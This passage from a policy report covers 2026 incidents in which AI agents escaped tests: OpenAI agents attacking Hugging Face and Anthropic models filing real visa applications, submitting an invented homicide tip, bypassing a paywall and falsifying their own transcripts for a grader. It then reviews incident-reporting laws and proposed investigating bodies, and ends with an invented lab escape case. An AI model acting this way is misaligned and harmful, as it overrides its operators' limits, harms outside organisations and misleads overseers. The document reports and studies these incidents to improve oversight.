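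METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by 4 November, eight weeks after the September announcement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the research study released on 5 November was separate from the inquiry into the incidents.

### What Anthropic reported in October

Anthropic kept searching its transcripts for less serious events. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which it published on 9 October, describes models that exploited a flaw in a server, worked around fees and access restrictions, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it.

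The State Department supplied details that Anthropic had left out. It confirmed that an Anthropic model had filed 20 visa applications on the department's live website, and said it had processed none of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives the months as May and August without suggesting that they fell in different years. If PJ Media is right, Anthropic told the department about most of the applications more than a year after they were filed.

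Anthropic named none of the organisations involved, saying that they had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. It also didn't disclose how many incidents it had found, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on The Washington Post's coverage. The report quotes Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, as calling the disclosures insufficient and urging Anthropic to investigate the causes further.

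The Philadelphia police were more critical. On 18 July a Claude model had invented a tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted it through a police website, where a spam filter caught it. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* quotes the department as calling the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic had searched for the most serious incidents first, which is sensible and may explain why it didn't find the tip until late September, but doesn't explain why it took another nine days to tell the police.

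The organisation that receives a report may also keep it from the public. In Georgia, a Claude model bypassed a paywall to collect aggregate vote counts. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* reports that Anthropic told the state and the White House about three weeks before the public found out. Federal officials urged the state to disclose the incident, but it did not.

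Self-reporting revealed these events sooner than an outside body probably could have, since only Anthropic had the transcripts. But the company chose what to search for first and how much to publish. OpenAI had made a different choice when its agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. It did not disclose the hijacking until Reuters did, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

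### The Senate and the FTC

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company is not legally required to answer a senator's letter, but if it refuses, a Senate committee can subpoena documents or testimony. Anyone who defies the subpoena or knowingly lies to the committee risks prosecution. The committee cannot fine the company for the incident.

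Congressional staff would struggle to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts without outside help. They are better equipped to read emails and question managers. They could ask OpenAI why its staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, a question that METR's investigation at the company did not cover. A hearing could put the answers on the public record. But senators also use hearings to attract attention, and an executive who expects hostile questions is likely to prepare with lawyers.

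The FTC enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably did not prompt it. The FTC may be more interested in what the companies promised their customers than in why particular agents misbehaved.

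The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand. Its staff includes technologists as well as lawyers and economists. It normally keeps its investigations confidential, so other developers may learn nothing unless it brings a case, reaches a settlement or publishes a study. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek an order that changes how the company operates, and then penalties if the company breaks the order.

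Anthropic has given employees who speak to METR permission to share confidential information, but this does not create a legal privilege, so the FTC could in principle demand METR's interview notes. European aviation law and England's safe space, by contrast, restrict such use of witnesses' accounts.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said the model had been searching for answers during a test and had not obtained personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August, while reviewing other incidents after the attack on Hugging Face.

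It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. That was 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. An Australian committee can summon a witness who is in the country, but it has little practical power to compel one who stays in the United States.

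The committee still obtained a useful explanation from Kwon. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical staff. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The company has since decided to notify those affected even when its information is incomplete.

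A victim needs an early warning so that it can fix the vulnerability and preserve its logs, and it can do both without knowing why the agent acted as it did. The NTSB, facing the same problem, publishes preliminary facts long before it determines a cause. OpenAI seems to have treated notifying victims and explaining the agent's behavior as a single task.

Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI reported another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon attributed this to new real-time monitoring and said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

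The committee's 12 members had to rely on OpenAI for the technical facts. The week before the hearing, the company said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, using around 7,000 processors and spending more than $500,000 a day. It had already notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. No parliamentary committee could repeat a search of that size. A separate government taskforce is investigating the breaches and should at least be able to compare OpenAI's account with the agencies' own logs.

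The government is also considering whether the breach broke Australian law. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 generally prevents a court from using evidence given to a parliamentary committee to establish liability, so Kwon could admit mistakes at the hearing with some protection. That protection does not cover OpenAI's apology in a blog post or the company's records.

### How the inquiries affected one another

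| Inquiry | Power to compel evidence | Technical skill | Public product | Penalties it could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own review | Controls its own records and staff | High | Company reports and one full transcript | None directly |
| METR at Anthropic | None; depends on the agreement | High | Findings not yet published by early November | None directly |
| Senate | Committee subpoena | Limited without outside experts | Possible hearings or report | For contempt or false statements, not for the incident |
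| FTC | Demands that a court can enforce | Some in-house technologists | Usually nothing before a case or settlement | Binding orders, and penalties mainly for breaking them |
| Australian committee | Summons, with little reach abroad | Relies on witnesses | Public hearings | None for the incident |

The inquiries helped one another mainly by giving companies a reason to search their own records. OpenAI's disclosure in July led directly to Anthropic's review. Anthropic then found its fourth incident because it had to prepare transcripts for METR, before the outside investigators had started work. Anthropic's larger search also allowed it to tell the Australian committee that it had looked for similar breaches of government websites and found none.

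Two organisations can also publish separate accounts of the same incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October together with a new report from the institute. Readers can compare the two accounts, but neither organisation was disinterested, because Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

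There is no public evidence that the Senate or FTC inquiries have discouraged witnesses from talking to METR, delayed its work or drawn on its findings. But the risk is real because, as Hoefer points out, a candid incident report that sets out what engineers knew and when could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. Anthropic's October report, published nine days after the FTC inquiry became public, gave few details, but the company had other reasons for leaving them out. OpenAI's faster warning to New South Wales suggests that public criticism can speed up the first notice. It is harder to tell whether criticism makes companies more open about the causes, because a first notice contains so little about them.

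## What AI law requires after a serious incident, and proposals for an investigating body

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let METR investigate their 2026 incidents. California and the European Union require AI developers to report certain incidents to an authority, and New York will do the same from January 2027. None of these laws requires anyone outside the company to investigate.

### California's reporting duty

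California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and as a milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

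A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, the limit falls to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, so the developer does not have to explain the cause.

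The Office of Emergency Services cannot fine anyone, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, for example for failing to report an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law exempts the reports from California's public records act, so the public, including victims and other developers, has no right to see them, but officials with the power to punish can still receive them.

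SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone dies or is injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single event. The fourth, which requires no harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

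Californian officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The attack probably fell outside the definitions because, although OpenAI lost control of its agents, there were no reports of injuries or of damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The deception category fits better, since some agents falsified their own transcripts and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. But the outside investigators thought the falsification was aimed at an automated grader. Officials would also have had to decide that it showed a higher risk of catastrophe, though a stricter official might have done so.

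If one agent had also crashed a hospital's computers and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, even though its own mistakes would have been the same. The law makes the duty to report depend largely on luck, and excludes most of the near misses that investigators could learn from.

California's law does cover internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Because these summaries cover potential harms, they cannot replace an account of an incident that has occurred.

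New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators rewrote much of the act in early 2026 to follow California's, so it is unlikely to cover many more near misses than California's does.

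### The European Union's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, and another for the general-purpose models that many systems run on.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives the provider 15 days to report a serious incident to a national market surveillance authority. The limit is 10 days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, and must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence only weakly, because the provider has to give notice but does not need permission. It will also have little effect for now, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, according to *Regulating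 AI Agents*.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives more precise deadlines:

| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
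| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, neither of which California requires. It also calls for data on near misses connected with the incident, but a near miss on its own does not trigger a report.

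The five-day category includes cyberattacks, so it appears to cover the attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear how far the duty applies to a model that a company never puts on the market, like the one responsible for most of that attack. OpenAI notified the EU authorities anyway. But as GovAI points out, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers across the industry.

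The AI Office can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. The office that receives a company's frank analysis of its mistakes therefore also decides on the fine.

The EU could separate reporting from liability by barring the AI Office from using a company's own report as evidence against it. The office could still rely on logs, emails and other records. Fear of a fine is most likely to affect what a company says about the cause of an incident. An authority can easily check whether a report has arrived, but it is much harder to tell whether the company has left out an embarrassing cause. That is a reason to offer the protection, despite the objection that companies should not need a reward for filing reports the law already requires.

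### The American voluntary schemes of October 2026

No federal law covers the reporting of AI incidents. Hoefer describes two voluntary arrangements that the government set up after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed visa applications on a live government website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

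A day later NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced agents. These define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on it or ability to oversee it. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near-miss* is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

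Under these definitions, the attack on Hugging Face would be both a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. The agents' earlier use of a message board might have qualified as an incident when an internal team first saw it, weeks before the attack.

The practices treat an action differently if an attacker directed it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent reads (prompt injection). This distinction is useful because the remedies differ, but a company may have to read the transcripts closely to know which kind of incident occurred. Requiring companies to settle this before reporting would delay the warning.

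The agencies also ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root causes and strengthen controls before restarting. OpenAI could have benefited from stronger controls in early July, when it let its tests resume with new restrictions that failed within days.

| | California | New York | EU code of practice | NIST, NSA and CISA practices |
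|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | From January 2027 | Voluntary means of meeting a legal duty | Voluntary |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for the first report | No legal deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | The three agencies |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Largely as in California | Only if connected with a serious incident | Yes |
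| Internal use | Yes | Largely as in California | Unclear for models never put on the market | Yes, in training and evaluation |
| Who investigates | No one has to | No one has to | The company | The company |
| Who can punish | Attorney general | Attorney general | AI Office | Nobody, under the practices themselves |

The scheme with the broadest definition is thus the only one that a company can ignore. All four schemes leave any investigation to the company.

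### A federal investigator with subpoenas

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body, modeled on the NTSB, to investigate serious AI incidents. They made the proposal in a Guardian article, which Common Dreams quotes in *'Urgency Is Real'*. They wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to examine the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

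The proposed body could compel documents and testimony. It would have its own staff to examine AI systems and could work with outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it would open an investigation only after a clear trigger and limit the investigation to that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and a single agency would have priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

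Such a body could have asked why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, which METR's agreement with the company did not cover. It could also have chosen which dates to examine. Of the bills that followed, Senator Markey's bill for a board with subpoena power is the closest to this design.

The rule for which incidents trigger an investigation would matter as much as the power to issue subpoenas. If Congress copied California's definition of an incident, the new body would probably have no authority to investigate an attack like the one that prompted the proposal.

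### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI proposes seven additions to the existing reporting laws. One would extend them to near misses, and another to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Either change might have made the attack on Hugging Face reportable.

A third recommendation is to investigate sufficiently serious incidents and near misses independently. Governments would have to define "sufficiently serious" carefully. Anthropic's scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts but found nothing as serious as the four incidents it already knew about. Investigators need an equivalent of the NRC's risk estimate to choose among so many events, but no available failure rates for AI agents are as reliable as those for diesel generators.

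The brief also calls for more reliable attribution, which means establishing whose agent took an action. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the victim could have identified the source at once, OpenAI might have preserved its records sooner.

Rules on what data a developer must keep would help for the same reason. OpenAI's outside investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before the company copied it. A rule could require a developer to store transcripts where its agents cannot change them, and to keep them long enough for someone to find an old incident. Anthropic discovered one of its four incidents about seven months after it occurred.

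GovAI also suggests piloting a *safe harbour*, which shields a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. A pilot makes sense because the evidence from aviation that protection increases reporting is based mostly on counts of reports, and it covers individuals more than companies. Officials could compare how soon companies report and how much they disclose about causes with and without the protection.

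Under the last recommendation, developers would then have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check that they fixed them, and other developers would receive the lessons. OpenAI's plan after the attack on Hugging Face assigned no outside body to check its progress.

### One agency that investigates and gives orders

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a single government agency that would receive reports, investigate them and order improvements. The proposal covers only extreme threats, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control.

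Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model does not pose a threat to national security. Each claim would need evidence. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone without security expertise find and exploit a weakness in real software. An incident would be any event that weakens one of these claims.

If a customer with no such expertise used the model to break into a test copy of her employer's network, the developer would have to report it within 24 hours, even though nobody was harmed, because the event contradicts the claim. This definition includes near misses without requiring officials to list every possible kind in advance. Its weakness is that it depends on what the developer chose to claim, and a vague claim is harder to contradict than a precise one.

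The agency could coordinate an emergency response. It could then test the model extensively, gain some access to its internal workings, read the relevant documents and look for root causes. Finally, it could require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to change their safety and security procedures, whereas the NTSB's recommendations are not binding.

Ortega justifies each part by comparing it to similar rules in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents. Aviation is a weaker precedent for a single agency than nuclear power, because in aviation the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules.

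The regime would also cover only models that a developer has released to the public. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. The incidents of 2026 are a strong reason to do so, since most occurred in testing and they often involved models that the public could not use.

### What the FRONTIER Act would and would not do

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill follows California's four kinds of incident, but it counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control even if no one is killed or injured. It doesn't define "loss of control", but the ordinary meaning of the phrase covers agents that escape a test and break into another company.

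A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The 72-hour reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review each one.

The bill does not provide for an investigation after that review. It gives the Under Secretary no power to subpoena records or question employees about an incident, and creates no team that could do so. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation.

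The nearest substitute is an *independent verification organisation*, a licensed private assessor that the largest developers would have to hire. This duty would apply to companies that have revenue above $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The assessor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any important limits on its access.

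An assessor could presumably examine an incident as part of this work, and might know the company well enough to do it quickly. But its task is to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, and it might have approved the ones that failed. Smaller developers also would not have to hire an assessor.

The bill is more detailed about emergencies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order based on a preliminary finding would last up to 45 days, and one based on a full finding up to 90, with the possibility of renewal. The developer could request a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

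The Commerce Department would both receive incident reports and issue emergency orders. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, and could sue for up to $1 million a day when developers broke the reporting rules. The bill limits access to people who need the information but does not restrict how they may use the reports. It also has no protection for employees who speak up, although Obernolte has proposed a separate bill on whistleblowers.

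Critics have also questioned whether the new office would be strong enough. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online essay, points out that the Under Secretary could raise but not lower the threshold of computing power that brings a developer under the law. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the office would have to ask Congress to act.

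As introduced, the bill would prevent states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. The sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not appeared.

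The bill had not passed by the end of November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

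A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, but it might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a structured test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

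### One agency or two

An agency that both investigates and regulates can act on its own findings. If it discovers that AI agents can escape through a common software package, it can order every developer to remove the package the same week. A separate investigator would have to persuade a regulator first. A single agency would also need fewer specialists than two would, and specialists are scarce and AI companies can pay them much more than the government can.

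The main disadvantage of having one agency both order safeguards and investigate incidents is that, after a second incident, it would have to investigate whether its own safeguards had failed. It might prefer to blame the company for applying them badly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts some of this risk, but after similar objections the British government dropped its plan to merge England's health care investigators with a regulator.

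Separate agencies for investigation and enforcement are therefore better for the most serious incidents, if the investigator can recommend urgent changes before it finishes its investigation. A regulator could examine lesser incidents itself, because they do not justify the extra delay.

### Compulsion or consent

OpenAI's invitation to METR led to a detailed public report within a month of the agreement. A company that receives a subpoena may challenge it in court. Even an agency with unlimited legal power would learn very little if it had no one who could read a million-token transcript. If a company consents, outsiders can also begin investigating before Congress passes any legislation.

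But a company that consents to an investigation can limit the questions, as OpenAI's agreement with METR did. The least cooperative developer might not invite investigators at all, and it could be the one that most needs investigating.

An investigator can combine voluntary cooperation with legal compulsion. The NTSB invites companies to help while keeping the power to compel them, and Arnold and Llerena's plan to work with groups such as METR would allow the same. A company is more likely to offer generous terms if it knows an investigator can otherwise impose them. But if the investigator can force employees to answer questions, fairness requires some limit on using their answers to prosecute them, as the English court recognised after the Shoreham crash.

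### Whether to protect companies as well as people

SB 53 strengthens protection for whistleblowers, whereas the kind of safe harbour GovAI wants to test would mainly benefit companies. The argument for protecting companies is that they hold the transcripts and usually learn of an incident first. Even a fully protected engineer cannot report an event that her employer has never searched for. Anthropic examined hundreds of millions of transcripts though no law required it to, but a company that expected a fine for each discovery might search less thoroughly.

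A company also has much more money and legal help than an engineer, and it decides how much to spend on safety. If it could avoid all penalties by reporting promptly, it might treat incidents as an ordinary part of development. Victims would reasonably object if reporting also prevented them from suing.

A narrower safe harbour would partly answer this objection. It could reduce the regulator's fine for a mistake that the company reported early and fully, without limiting victims' claims or access to the underlying logs. It should not cover a company that had ignored the same problem before. Employees need broader protection for what they tell investigators, since they risk their careers and had less say in the decisions.

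### Objections to a new investigating body

Investigations of AI agents are expensive, as OpenAI's search of its own records showed. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that effective oversight requires deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide. The industry group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers AI laws in general, so it is of little use for working out what an investigating body would cost.

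The body could keep its costs down by investigating only a few incidents a year and requiring the company to supply the computing power and search its own records. Investigators would then have to test whether the search was complete, as METR's team did at OpenAI.

An investigating board could become politicised, with officials investigating companies they dislike and sparing their friends. Senator Markey, who wants to create such a board, predicted after his party's victory in November that Democrats would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Executives who read that might doubt that a new board would be neutral.

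His bill's limit on how many members may come from one party should help. Fixed terms may help less than they once did, because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 weakened agency officials' protection against dismissal. A precise trigger that requires the board to investigate would probably help more, because members would have less choice over whom to investigate. Leaving the work to existing institutions would not remove politics either, since Congress chooses its own targets and the Super Intelligence Force answers to the White House.

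An investigation could expose trade secrets, because investigators would need details of how a company trains its models, which competitors would also like to have. The risk increases if investigators later take jobs at rival companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that parts of the industry objected to the audits and data-sharing in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor.

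Investigators should have access to sensitive evidence even when there is good reason to limit what they publish. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors full access while letting companies require them to read sensitive material on the premises and take no copies. An investigating body could work the same way. It should also make the final decision on redactions, because a company has an interest in treating embarrassing facts as secrets.

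A full account of how AI agents broke into a network could help someone else do the same. Some incidents will involve military systems or models that foreign governments want to steal. These national security concerns may explain why the White House assigned a Pentagon official to design its reporting process.

Investigators could put the technical details of an attack in a restricted annex and publish the rest once the victims had fixed the weaknesses. The Cyber Safety Review Board published a detailed report on Chinese hackers even though its members included officials from the FBI and the NSA. But if reports go mainly to security agencies, a developer with the same flaw may never hear of it.

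## The cases compared and applied to an AI laboratory

The table compares six investigations by the eight choices that shape an inquiry. The first column gives the NRC's current rules, and each of the others shows what happened in a particular case.

| Choice | NRC incident team | NTSB at Tempe | Law firm at Cruise | Review board on Microsoft | Outside team at OpenAI | Anthropic's own review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
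| Trigger | Risk estimate and listed criteria | A pedestrian's death | A crash and a dispute over its disclosure | An intrusion the DHS secretary chose | Agents' attack on another company | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Convener | Head of the NRC's staff | The NTSB | Cruise and General Motors | DHS secretary | OpenAI, by agreement | Anthropic |
| Team | Experts without a significant past role at the plant | NTSB staff, with company engineers helping on facts | Lawyers and an engineering consultancy | Officials and industry members | Three AI researchers | Company staff |
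| Powers | Quarantine, and control over restart | Subpoena | The company's authority over its staff and files | None | Requests only | Control of its own records |
| Deadline | 45 days | Target of 12 to 24 months; took 20 | Took under four months | Took almost eight months | Took 28 days from the agreement | First account in a week, revised six weeks later |
| Product | Public report and tasks for NRC staff | Public report and recommendations | Report that Cruise chose to publish | Public report and recommendations | Redacted public report without recommendations | Company posts and one full transcript |
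| Protection of evidence | Equipment hold | Conclusions barred from damages suits | Legal privilege possible | Limits on sharing company information | Message board copied a week after the attack | Left to the company |
| Relation to enforcement | Other NRC staff handle violations | Prosecutors acted separately | Regulators and prosecutors acted in parallel | Justice Department and FBI officials sat on the board | Congress and the FTC opened their own inquiries | The FTC opened its own inquiry |

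In every case, the people who built or ran the system held most of the evidence and often gave the first account. The first accounts from Cruise, Microsoft and Anthropic were all wrong or incomplete, so investigators gain a lot by getting the original records within days.

The cases differ most in whether investigators could examine the body that appointed them. An NRC incident team must ask whether the NRC acted properly, and Cruise's lawyers questioned its managers, but OpenAI's agreement did not cover how its staff had responded. Legal compulsion affected who chose the questions more than how much evidence investigators obtained. However, the companies that cooperated voluntarily all had reputations or permits to protect, so a company with less to lose might behave differently.

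No rule in any of the six cases made punishment wait for the report, so they offer little direct evidence about deferring enforcement.

### An invented incident and a charter

In this invented case, an AI laboratory is testing whether agents can make a weather-forecasting program run faster. On a Friday evening it starts 600 runs in a test environment that should have no internet access. Some agents discover that an internal server for software packages forwards requests to outside addresses. They find a university login in a public sample file and use it to run their programs on the university's computers.

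At 23:10 a monitor raises an alert, which the researcher on call closes as a false alarm. On Saturday morning a university administrator notices 212 unfamiliar jobs from the laboratory's network and shuts the account. A physicist gets her results a day late, but nobody loses any data.

Suppose the law has created an independent investigating body with subpoena power and a separate regulator that can fine developers and issue safety orders. A laboratory could adopt much of what follows by contracting with outside researchers, but a contract could not prevent a court from obtaining the researchers' interview notes.

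The body must investigate when an AI agent enters an outside system without permission and the developer's own controls fail to stop it, even if no harm results. The requirement that the controls fail keeps the number of cases manageable. The laboratory's case meets it because the university, rather than the laboratory's controls, ended the intrusion.

The body also accepts reports from victims. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

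*The questions.* The head of the investigating body signs a charter with six questions:

1. What did the agents do, in what order, and which systems did they reach?
2. Why could they reach the internet?
3. What in the task, the information they saw or their training made them likely to leave the test environment?
4. What did staff know at each point, and why did they act as they did?
5. Has the same model done this before, or is it doing so elsewhere?
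6. Did advice or decisions by the regulator or the investigating body contribute?

The charter excludes violations of the law and the decision to restart testing from the investigation, as the NRC rules do for an incident team. The investigation covers events from the start of the model's training. The team leader may extend this period without the laboratory's consent, because deciding when a single AI incident begins and ends is an open problem, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

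### The team and its conflicts of interest

The leader comes from the body's permanent staff and works with six specialists. The model behaviour specialist reads transcripts and designs reruns, and the training specialist examines which conduct the laboratory rewarded. A security specialist traces the route to the university and looks for others. An infrastructure engineer works out how the package server came to forward requests.

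The human factors specialist studies why the alert looked false to the researcher on call. The team's lawyer handles subpoenas and protects the interviews, but has no say in determining causes. Laboratory engineers may explain their systems but leave before the team discusses causes.

Anthropic has said that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. The charter's conflict-of-interest rule goes further:

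> No member may hold shares in this laboratory or a competitor, or be negotiating a job with either. No member may have worked on the model, the test or its approval. Members must disclose all paid work they did for AI developers, and all free computing they received from them, in the past three years. The body will publish these disclosures. Members may not work for the laboratory for a year after the report.

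The rule admits a competitor's former employee if she discloses the connection, and it requires at least one colleague without such ties to check her analysis. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for an AI developer would be simpler, but it would exclude many of the few people who can interpret these transcripts, because they learned to do so at the companies.

The investigating body chooses the members and pays for their computing, so the laboratory does not choose its own reviewers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites experts who worry about evaluators' independence when Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

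### What the laboratory must preserve

The evidence hold begins when the laboratory learns of the intrusion. Staff must copy the relevant records to storage that neither the agents nor the people involved can alter. They must also copy the package server before closing the route to the internet, unless the delay would increase the danger. Only the team leader can release an item from the hold.

An ordinary repair can destroy evidence. On 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of its package server. According to Wijk and colleagues, the switch erased the messages that agents had left on the old one.

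*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and lists the data investigators need to tell them apart. The first three rows below apply these categories to the invented case. The fourth follows Sidhu and colleagues, who recommend keeping a record of the organisational context too.

| Evidence | What the team requests | What it may explain |
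|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, written reasoning, actions and results from all 600 runs, with times | What the agents did and what information they had |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version, settings, random seeds, training data and methods, change logs, and supervised access to the model | Whether training or design made the conduct likely |
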